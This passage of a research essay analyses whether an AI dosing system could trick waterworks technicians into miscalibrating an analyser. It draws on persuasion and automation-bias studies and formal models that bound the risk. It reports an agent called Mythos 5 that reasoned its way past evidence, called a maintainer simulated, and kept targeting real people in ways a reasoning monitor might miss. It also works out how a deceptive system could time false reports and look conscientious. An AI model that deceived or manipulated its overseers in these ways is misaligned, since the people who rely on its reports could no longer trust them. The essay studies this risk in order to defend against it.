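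Opus 5.5's restraint is hard to interpret because the model more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test, and models that reason this way generally don't attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it too readily concluded that its surroundings were simulated.

### How a model can talk itself into a false report

When Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated, it often gave reasons that did not support the conclusion. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and found none for concluding that the maintainer was real.

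Ordinary carelessness should produce errors in both directions, so errors that all favour continuing need another explanation. The researchers think the pattern supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that its approach is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. They do not claim to have proved it. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* notes AISI's caution that written reasoning alone cannot establish what drove a model's actions, and that all of this work concerns cybersecurity tests. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

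Invalid reasoning can also mislead anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, which found that one of the company's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning made its actions appear justified. In the GitHub case, Anthropic says the safeguards on its general-release model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but those safeguards were off.

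Outside scrutiny of these findings is at an early stage. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent review. Separately, METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate some of the company's other incidents.

### From a software project to a safety instrument

The GitHub maintainer looked after software rather than a safety instrument, and the agent was trying to get a piece of data, not to make itself look safe. Neither AISI nor Anthropic describes an agent trying to get anyone to change a safety instrument. The incident is good evidence that an AI system can choose these methods without instructions to deceive, but much weaker evidence about how often one would choose them in a waterworks.

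Some of the differences make the waterworks safer. The agent on GitHub could open accounts and write to strangers, while a dosing system might have only a fault-report form, which would make invented identities much harder to use. The technician can also test the water.

Other differences favour the dosing system. The GitHub maintainer could inspect the proposed code, and an outsider could run it, because the harmful part was in the change itself. A maintainer can't tell from an offset of −1 alone whether it corrects an error or creates one. The GitHub agent also started with no track record, while a dosing system might have years of accurate reports.

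Motivated reasoning could affect fault reports too, although nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose the dosing system has trouble keeping the reading down to 3.5 mg/L. It might conclude from weak evidence that the analyser reads high, because that would mean the water is fine and its task is complete. It would then report a fault, and its reasoning would support the report. An engineer who searched that reasoning for a plan to deceive would not find one, yet the technician would receive the same message as if the system had made the fault up.

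## How well do people resist false reports and persuasion?

A technician who receives a false fault report can still protect the water by testing it. The earlier figure of 0.02 for q, the probability that a false report ends in a wrong offset, was only an assumption. Splitting q into two parts makes it easier to compare with published experiments:

q = (1 − v)d

Here v is the probability that the technician takes a proper grab sample before adjusting the analyser, and d is the probability that a technician who skips the sample defers to the report and changes the offset. The formula is an illustration for the imaginary plant and assumes that a proper sample always exposes a false report, which holds only when the report claims an error larger than the test's tolerance.

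Most of the relevant experiments concern d. Researchers mislead people who can't easily test a claim, and count how many give in.

### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a person arguing for one side, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, and the best of them could win £1,000.

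| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models (average of two studies) | 13.9 |

Among people who started on the opposite side from their persuader, 48 per cent had switched by the end of a conversation with an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. When people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

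The AI models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they made only about 12 claims and did only as well as the coached debaters. Matching coached debaters still makes a model strongly persuasive, so a slow or terse system isn't necessarily harmless.

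These figures are weak evidence of how often a technician would change an offset. Participants could not check a policy proposal the way a technician can check a reading against a grab sample, and moving an opinion slider had no consequences for them. The AI models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants surveyed again five to ten months later. Fading is less reassuring at a waterworks, because a technician needs to believe a false report only long enough to enter a new offset, which stays wrong until somebody corrects it.

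A result in one topic does not predict the result in another. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants read cards that favoured one side of a question about policy, investment or health. Others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. The model moved people most in finance and least in health, where it did worse than the cards in one comparison.

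The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations but not in others. In the policy conversations, this instruction raised the share of its messages containing such tactics from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, but the increase often made no measurable difference to what people believed or did. People were persuaded less in conversations where the model appealed to fear and guilt, though it may have used these appeals when people were already resisting. A plant that screens fault reports for threats and emotional language could therefore miss the persuasive reports.

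Questions with a right answer are closer to the technician's problem. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Some of them chatted with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People got 70.2 per cent right when working alone, 62.4 per cent when a person argued for the wrong answer, and 55.1 per cent when Claude did.

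Claude therefore reduced the number of questions they answered correctly by about a fifth. The reduction was slightly larger in a second experiment with DeepSeek v3. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may be more persuasive. However, the researchers banned participants from looking anything up, whereas people who maintain instruments can check a reading by taking a grab sample.

The quiz also gives some support to the earlier guess that a technician who catches one false report will trust the next one less. After participants had remained at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude's advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders. But about half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers, so participants had far more chances to notice one than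 a technician would have with a dosing system that files one false report among a hundred true ones.

### Spotting a false message

People in the political conversations were poor at noticing when their partner was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether the partner had "lied or made things up", and the correlation between their answers and a fact-check of what the partner had written was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A persuader can make a false claim by mistake, so this doesn't strictly test lie detection, but a technician faces the same difficulty with a mistaken fault report as with a fabricated one.

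Phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or handing over a password, test whether someone will act on a false message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared click rates for several kinds. The rate was 12 per cent in a control group and 54 per cent for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient. Emails that an AI system had tailored without help also reached 54 per cent. When people edited the AI system's emails, the rate rose only to 56 per cent.

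Newer models probably write better phishing emails, but the recent evidence covers how people rate these emails, not whether they click links in them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with moderate knowledge of phishing rated AI-written messages as realistic and not very suspicious. They were less suspicious when an email seemed personal or its sender seemed credible.

This is worrying for the waterworks because a fault report comes from the plant's own dosing system, about an analyser the technician knows, so it doesn't need to imitate a credible sender. But the 54 per cent figure is better evidence about opening a fault report than about acting on one. A click takes a second and usually involves no procedure, whereas an adjustment takes several steps, and the EPA's method calls for a test first.

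### Wrong advice from a trusted machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence. Experiments on clinicians are useful here because clinicians, like technicians, are trained and often have the evidence in front of them.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

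The design resembles the trust-building route described earlier, but it may exaggerate the effect of bad advice. The fall appears to be relative to mammograms with a correct suggestion, so it includes the loss of good advice as well as the influence of bad advice.

A cleaner measure counts only people who were right before they saw the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these cases, or 35 per cent.

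The same system raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. A hospital that looked only at the average might not notice the 17 cases. A plant could make the same mistake if it judged fault reports only by how many real faults the technicians fixed.

*Black Box Warning*, a review of AI in infectious-disease medicine, mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs. This study is closer still to instrument maintenance, because the clinicians could have read the heartbeat recording themselves, much as a technician can test the water.

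Studies of pathologists report much lower rates, partly because of what they count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue before seeing an AI system's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not change the 7 per cent rate but made the experts' errors larger.

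The choice of denominator matters even more in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI model. By a strict definition, they adopted the model's mistake in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2 per cent). But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so they adopted its mistake in 10 per cent of the cases where it made one. The 10 per cent figure is the relevant one for a maintainer, because q concerns only false reports.

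The most closely related industrial result is more encouraging. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people inspected items for faults with an AI system's help. Incorrect advice either made them less accurate or had no effect, and the researchers found little evidence of over-reliance. They doubted that this was because people had learned to distrust an unreliable system. However, the inspectors could see the item they were judging, whereas a technician can't see a calibration error by looking at the analyser.

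### Approving the fiftieth request

The experiments so far provide little evidence about v, the chance that the technician checks a report. This chance probably depends on how many reports arrive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among programmers using Claude Code, an AI tool that runs commands on their computers and by default asks permission first. After approving many requests, people stop paying close attention.

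Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, and the company therefore also ran a test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

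Technicians might do better than the testers, who were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the people who clicked through them fastest from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the testers could see the danger in the text of the command, whereas a technician could not tell from the text of a well-written false fault report that it was false.

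How people respond depends on the kind of request. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of those rejections will reflect a preference for a different design rather than a concern about safety, but they at least show that users read the plans.

Fault reports could resemble either kind of request, depending on the plant. At the rates in the earlier example, a single analyser produces 278 reports in 10,000 weeks, or about one every 36 weeks, and a technician might well treat each one as a notable event. A technician who looks after a hundred analysers would receive nearly three reports a week, most of them true. The alarms every few nights in the earlier example would be closer to the permission requests.

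### What makes people harder to mislead

Training does not fully protect people from bad advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave sound advice to one group and advice with deliberate errors to the other. The group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how much the course helped. Long experience does seem to help, although even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

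Asking for evidence can backfire if the system supplies it. In 25 of the 48 cases in which the physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician thought none of the system's sources supported its answer, and abandoned the right answer only twice. In the other 23, the physician thought at least one source did support it, and abandoned the right answer 15 times. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, and physicians who found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, but the difference is very large. *AI Consilium*, a study of AI second opinions, cites a similar result for pictures. According to its summary, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. A fault report that comes with a convincing graph of recent readings might likewise make a technician less careful.

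A second opinion from another source has a better record. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, three of which came with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice based on three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is modest and its size uncertain, and it would disappear if the rating models shared ChatGPT's errors.

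Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A technician who reads "the analyser is 1 mg/L high" before testing the water knows which result to expect, and may accept a careless sample that confirms it.

The technician's main advantage should be the ability to take a grab sample. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check independently, and testing chlorine with a handheld kit is much easier than getting a second biopsy.

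Some experts resist machines too much. Medical Economics reports that in about three-quarters of studies on the subject, people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do this most. A sceptical technician would have a low d but would also be slow to act on true reports, and the Buncefield depot shows the harm an unrepaired gauge can do. Taking more samples reduces the harm from false reports without this drawback, because a sample confirms a true report as readily as it exposes a false one.

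### How large could q be?

For someone who does not test the object, the studies' estimates of d range from about 10 per cent, for the lung pathologists, to about 80 per cent, for the inexperienced radiologists. The dermatology study provides the cleanest measure, and its 35 per cent is a reasonable middle value, but it is based on only 48 decisions and has a confidence interval of about 22 to 49 per cent.

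No such range exists for v. The table therefore shows q for several assumed values.

| Share of reports the technician tests properly (v) | q if d is 10% | q if d is 35% | q if d is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% | 80% |
| Half | 5% | 17.5% | 40% |
| 90% | 1% | 3.5% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.8% |

The assumption that q is 2 per cent now looks demanding, because with d at 35 per cent, technicians would have to test properly after about 94 per cent of reports. Even if they did so after 99 per cent, a year of independent weekly false reports would have a 17 per cent chance of causing at least one wrong offset.

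The true value of d could also lie outside the range. The medical AI systems mostly made ordinary mistakes or repeated errors that researchers had planted, and none was arguing to bring about a particular outcome. The persuasion experiments used capable models that argued hard, but the participants had no previous experience with the model and no record of its accuracy. A false report from a dosing system could combine a persuasive argument with trust earned over years. None of these experiments measured the effect of that combination, and none gave a technician a working gauge, a false report that it was broken, and a kit for testing it.

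No published trial appears to give a failure rate for instrument maintainers, and a figure from one plant might not hold at another, because v depends on workload, supervision and how long a sample takes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations test whether their staff can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. Its example is healthcare, but a waterworks could do the same by sending technicians an occasional false report and stopping any adjustment before it reached the analyser. The share of technicians who took a sample would estimate v, and the share of the others who tried to change the offset would estimate d.

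## Can a world model include a maintainer who may be persuaded?

To prove that the water stays below 4 mg/L, engineers need a world model that covers the technicians as well as the pipes, because the no-write rule still lets technicians change the offset. In the formal definition, a fault report is one of the AI system's actions, and the technician's response helps determine the world's next state. The model must therefore include what a technician might do after reading a report.

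Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model will often have to describe human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a description that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, because such a description would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest "nondeterminism" instead, where the model lists ways a person might behave without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier must check the specification against them all. They also allow a model to treat machinery rigorously and people more loosely.

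What the verifier can prove depends on how loosely the model describes the technician. Engineers could choose among at least four descriptions, drawn from computer security, formal verification and economics. None of that work concerns instrument maintenance, so the waterworks versions here are illustrations.

### A technician who might do anything

The most cautious description lets the technician set the offset b to any value at any time. A proof that holds under this description needs no assumption about people, but few proofs do hold under it. If the AI system keeps the reading at 3.5 mg/L, the true concentration is 3.5 − b, which stays below 4 only while b is above −0.5. Under this description the technician may set b to −1, which makes the true concentration 4.5 mg/L.

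The no-write rule still holds because it concerns only the AI system's commands. The chlorine limit would also hold, whatever the offset, if the dosing pump were too weak to bring the water to 4 mg/L even at full power. But a plant with such a pump could not raise the dose much in an emergency.

This description also leaves out the AI system's influence. If the technician might lower the offset with or without a report, the verifier has to reject every policy that relies on the analyser, even one under which the system never files a false report.

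Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, call a person who may follow any instruction, even an attacker's, an "untrained human". They used Tamarin, a program that proves security properties or finds attacks, to study ways for a person to log in to a server through a computer that an attacker controls. No protocol can protect a secret that an untrained human knows, because the attacker can ask for it. But in the Phoolproof protocol, the person enters a message on a phone, which signs it before sending it through the computer. The attacker cannot forge the signature, so it shows that the person sent the message, even if that person is an untrained human.

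An analyser that accepted only offsets signed by a technician would give the waterworks a similar guarantee. The signature would prove that the technician entered −1, but not that the analyser needed it.

### A technician who keeps certain rules

Standard tools for analysing protocols go to the opposite extreme. According to *X Men*, a paper on protocols that involve people, these tools let attackers do whatever they can but assume everyone else follows the specification. Basin and colleagues work between the extremes. They start with an untrained human and add simple rules the person always keeps, such as entering a password only on their own phone. Tamarin then disregards every sequence of events in which the person breaks a rule.

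In one of their cases, a phone displays a transaction and the person presses OK to confirm it. An untrained human presses OK without reading, so an attacker's transaction goes through, and no combination of the paper's four rules prevents this. The researchers then changed the protocol so that the phone also displays a code the person must type in. People now have to look at the screen, but an untrained human can still copy the code and ignore the transaction. The attack fails only if the person also follows a rule to compare the displayed transaction with the one they wrote down.

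A maintenance form could have the same weakness. A technician can tick a box marked "sample taken" without taking a sample. A field for the kit's result at least gives them a reason to read the kit, though they may still not compare the result with the analyser's reading.

Suppose technicians change the offset only to match a proper grab sample, and the kit is accurate to within 0.1 mg/L. If the analyser starts out correct and does not drift, the verifier can prove that its offset is never wrong by more than 0.1. A system that holds the reading at 3.5 then keeps the water between 3.4 and 3.6. The proof holds for any report, however persuasive, because the rule does not depend on reports. A false report makes the plant take an extra sample but does no other harm.

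Everything now depends on the technician following the rule, and a persuasive report may lead the technician to break it. Basin and colleagues assume in their model that people never misapply a rule they know, but they accept that most people do not fit neatly into their categories. They also allow the attacker to trick any number of other people. At the waterworks, a clerk misled about the strength of the standard solution could undermine the work of a technician who followed the rule perfectly.

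A later paper, *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* (2022), combines four kinds of human threat in different ways and checks the security properties against each combination. A "ceremony" is a protocol that includes its human users. The same method might show engineers that the chlorine limit still holds if a technician answers reports late, but not if the technician skips samples. It would not show how often technicians skip samples, and skipping one in a million would invalidate the proof just as skipping one in ten would.

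### A technician whose error rate lies in a range

The model needs probabilities to account for frequency. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

A very small world model for the waterworks has two states, "offset right" and "offset wrong", and the AI system can either file a false report or do nothing. If the offset is right, a false report makes it wrong with probability q and leaves it right with probability 1 − q. Doing nothing leaves the state unchanged. The model has no transition out of "offset wrong", so that it can be used to calculate the chance of at least one unneeded intervention.

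Nobody knows q exactly, but an interval Markov decision process gives each probability a lower and an upper limit, such as 0.001 and 0.05, and requires the probabilities leading out of each state to add up to 1. *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (2024) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Givan and colleagues.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains the calculation as a game against an imaginary opponent, "nature", which chooses the worst probabilities the intervals allow. A specification that holds against nature holds for every technician whose rates lie within the intervals.

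Write h for the upper limit on q, and Pₙ for the worst-case chance of at least one unneeded intervention from n false reports. P₀ is zero. With n reports to come, either the next one succeeds or it fails and leaves n − 1, so

Pₙ = the largest value of q + (1 − q)Pₙ₋₁ that the interval allows.

This expression rises with q, so nature chooses h every time, and

Pₙ = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If the chance that a single false report persuades a technician is between 0.001 and 0.05, a year of weekly false reports has a worst-case chance of 93 per cent of succeeding at least once. If every technician were at the lower limit, the chance would be 5 per cent.

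The formula has the same form as the earlier one with a fixed q, but the reports no longer need to be independent. Technicians may become more wary or more trusting over the year, as long as the chance that they fall for the next false report, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds h.

### A year of false reports

The table gives the chance of at least one unneeded intervention in a year. The figures are exact if the reports are independent and each succeeds with probability h, and they are upper bounds if h is only the upper end of an interval for that probability.

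| Chance that a false report succeeds (h) | One false report a week | Four false reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Almost 100% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 65% | 8% |
| 0.0025 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.0002 | 1% | 0.08% |

To keep the yearly chance below 1 per cent, h must be less than 1 − 0.99^(1/n), which is about 0.0002 for weekly reports and about 0.0025 for four a year. If technicians who skip the sample defer to the report 35 per cent of the time, as in the dermatology study, they can skip it after at most about one report in 1,800 when reports are weekly, or about one in 140 when there are four a year.

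The number n should also be estimated conservatively. Engineers can count the system's reports but can't tell how many are false, so for a proof to hold even if the system is deceptive, every report has to be counted as possibly false.

An average acceptance rate can understate the risk if the system chooses when to act. Suppose technicians are alert 84 per cent of the time, when they accept 0.5 per cent of false reports, and trusting the other 16 per cent, when they accept 10 per cent. Tests at random moments would give an average of about 2 per cent. But a system that could recognise a trusting technician, and saved its four false reports for those moments, would have a 34 per cent chance of success in a year instead of 8 per cent. Engineers can represent this by splitting "offset right" into two states, one with alert technicians and one with trusting technicians, and having the verifier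 search for the worst timing.

Engineers may also know how rates in different states are related, for example that a trusting technician is always 20 times as likely to accept a false report as an alert one. Using that knowledge could tighten the limit, but Suilen and colleagues report that problems with such links between states are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly. If the engineers ignore the link, the limit is still valid but may be looser than necessary.

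The lower limit matters when the specification requires something to happen eventually, such as the repair of a faulty analyser. Suppose the chance that a technician responds to a true report in a given week lies between 0 and 0.9. The chance could be zero every week, so the verifier can't prove that anyone will ever repair the analyser. If the lower limit is 0.01 instead, a repair is certain in the long run.

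*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method of proof also depends on whether any possible transition has a lower limit of zero on its probability. If none does, verifiers can use the standard techniques for ordinary Markov decision processes. Otherwise nature can remove a transition altogether, and verifiers need stricter techniques designed for games. An engineer who sets every lower limit to zero to be safe makes the proof harder and may lose the guarantee that honest reports lead to repairs.

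### A technician who reasons perfectly

Economists have modelled a person who knows that someone is trying to influence them and draws exactly the right conclusions. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He must report his findings honestly, but he chooses how to investigate.

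A perfectly informative investigation would lead to convictions in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Although the judge knows how he designed it, she still convicts in 60 per cent of cases, and half of the people she convicts are innocent.

Suppose the analyser at the waterworks has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty on each occasion, and the technician adjusts it if the AI system's report makes a fault at least 50 per cent likely. The system's objective is to maximise the number of adjustments. Over 1,000 occasions, it reports all 100 real faults and also reports a fault on 100 of the 900 occasions when the analyser is sound. Half of the fault reports are true, so the technician acts on all 200, and half of the adjustments are unneeded. If the system made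 any more false reports, fewer than half of its fault reports would be true, and the technician would ignore them all.

The limit of 20 per cent follows from a property of correct reasoning. Let p be the chance of a fault before any report, and t the belief at which the technician acts, with p below t. If the technician updates correctly, their beliefs after the report must average out to p. The belief is at least t whenever they act and at least zero otherwise, so p is at least t times the probability that they act. Therefore

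probability of acting ≤ p/t.

A technician who acts only on beliefs of at least t is wrong in at most a share 1 − t of those cases, so the probability of an unneeded intervention is at most (1 − t)p/t. With p at 10 per cent, these limits are:

| Belief needed before acting (t) | Most often the system can trigger an adjustment | Most often the adjustment is unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
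| 80% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 10.1% | 0.1% |

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an unneeded adjustment does nine times as much harm as leaving a real fault alone, the technician should adjust the instrument only when the probability of a fault is at least 90 per cent. A higher threshold greatly reduces the harm a deceptive system can do, but the technician will also ignore honest reports that are not accurate enough to meet it.

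Even if the technician reasons perfectly, a low threshold for acting gives weak protection over a year. In the earlier example, the analyser is faulty in 2 per cent of weeks. If the technician acts when 50 per cent sure of a fault, the system can cause an unneeded adjustment in up to 2 per cent of weeks, which gives up to a 65 per cent chance of at least one over 52 independent weeks. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, the technician would need to be about 99 per cent sure before acting.

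The system's best policy also makes it look conscientious. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that the action is right. At the waterworks, this means that the system reports every real fault, so a manager who checked only for missed faults would find none.

The approach requires listing the possible states of the world, which a commenter in a LessWrong discussion also titled *Bayesian Persuasion* expects to be practically impossible in most cases. This is less of a problem for a technician who only needs to know whether one analyser reads correctly.

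### Why real technicians may exceed the limit

The limit p/t applies only if the technician knows the system's reporting policy, including how often it reports a fault when there is none. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the receiver sees the policy and that the sender cannot distort or conceal the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* allows distortion. In its example, a country's leader sometimes replaces the central bank's message with her own, and a firm that reads the message does not know whether she has. A technician who knew how often distortion happened could account for it, so distortion alone does not invalidate the limit.

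A technician who is mistaken about the policy has no such protection. Suppose a long record of accurate reports has led the technician to give each new one a 65 per cent chance of being right. If the system starts reporting a fault every time, it will get an adjustment every time until the technician notices the change. With p at 10 per cent, 90 per cent of those adjustments are unneeded.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender cannot pay the receiver or otherwise change the receiver's costs and benefits. A dosing system that uses pressure or inducement may do so. If a deadline makes the technician willing to act when 20 per cent sure instead of 50, the limit on how often the system can persuade the technician to act rises from 20 to 50 per cent of occasions.

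People also misjudge probabilities. Bervoets, Faure and Renou mention several known patterns, including base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how common something was to begin with. A technician who reasons as if faults occurred 25 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent, can be led to act 40 per cent of the time. One who reasons as if the figure were 50 per cent will act every time, even if the system always reports a fault and its reports therefore carry no information.

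If engineers knew how a technician erred, they could calculate a new limit. de Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that Kamenica and Gentzkow's method extends to many incorrect ways of updating beliefs. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) works out how much a sender can achieve when the receiver's choices are only approximately optimal. Small errors may do little damage. For example, if a technician acts at 40 per cent belief instead of 50, the limit rises from 20 to 25 per cent. Some errors help the receiver, and Bervoets and colleagues cite work in which such errors lead senders to reveal more.

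Repetition is more worrying. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) argues that releasing information gradually matters particularly when the receiver does not follow Bayes's rule, the correct formula for updating beliefs. A perfect reasoner learns nothing from hearing the same report twice. Suppose, however, that a technician starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the analyser is faulty, and doubles the odds each time the system sends the same report. After four messages the odds are 16 to 9, a probability of 64 per cent, and the technician adjusts the analyser although only the first message contained any evidence.

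### Can any limit hold against a better persuader?

A technician's error rate depends on who writes the reports and how well, unlike the failure rate of a worn membrane, which does not rise because somebody wants it to. Even a carefully measured error rate could be out of date as soon as the plant installed a more capable AI system. People also change with experience. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose safety record might stop applying if human drivers got used to them and began to drive more aggressively around them.

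Some researchers would reject the numbers altogether. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) report that some consider classic failure-rate and probabilistic methods inapplicable to loss of control in complex systems that include AI. They use a safety-engineering method that traces how control can break down even when every component works as intended. The method suits the waterworks sequence, in which the pump, the analyser and the reporting channel all function. But managers could not use it to estimate whether to expect one wrong offset a year or one a century. The literature described in the paper also includes calls for new kinds of probabilistic assessment.

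Interval models avoid part of the objection because they do not need a fixed rate. Suilen and colleagues distinguish models in which each probability stays fixed from models in which it may change at every step. For intervals like those at the waterworks, the worst case is the same either way. The yearly limit therefore covers a system that improves its wording from month to month, as long as it never pushes the rate above h. The dispute is then whether anyone can justify a value of h below 1.

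Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the most alarming AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that such plans can work only in a world predictable enough to model. By that reasoning, a system that could reliably manipulate technicians would show that technicians are predictable. This gives only limited support to the idea that engineers can model technicians well enough, because the system needs just one approach that works, while the engineers need a limit that covers every approach. Whatever the system has learned about technicians may also be in a form that the engineers cannot read.

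They also make a more practical suggestion, which is to approve an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again, shut down or switch to a safe mode. A plant could give its value of h an expiry date and discard the value whenever it installed a new version of the system. This would not help if a system became more persuasive during the approved period, or had been holding back while the engineers measured the rate.

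The remaining option is to choose a very high h and see what the verifier can still prove. It can prove very little if the technician's resistance is the only protection, since even with h at 0.35, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of four false reports succeeds. With h at 1, the model again allows the technician to do anything.

The result is better if something else can correct the mistake. Suppose each weekly comparison detects a wrong offset with probability at least 0.9, whatever the system has said. The chance that a false report leads to an offset that survives two comparisons is then at most h × 0.1 × 0.1. With four reports a year, the yearly limit is 1.4 per cent if h is 0.35 and 3.9 per cent if h is 1. The engineers can therefore prove a useful limit even if they assume that technicians believe every false report.

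But the 0.9 also depends on what people do. A system that could not widen the range any further for fault reports could influence the weekly comparison instead, for example by persuading the technician that last week's sample was good enough for this week.

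## Does limiting what the system can say limit its influence?

Engineers who don't know how well technicians would resist a persuasive report could restrict the reports instead. They might allow the AI system only a few fixed messages, or none. Computer scientists have precisely defined the strictest version, in which nothing one party does affects what another party sees.

### Deleting the system's commands

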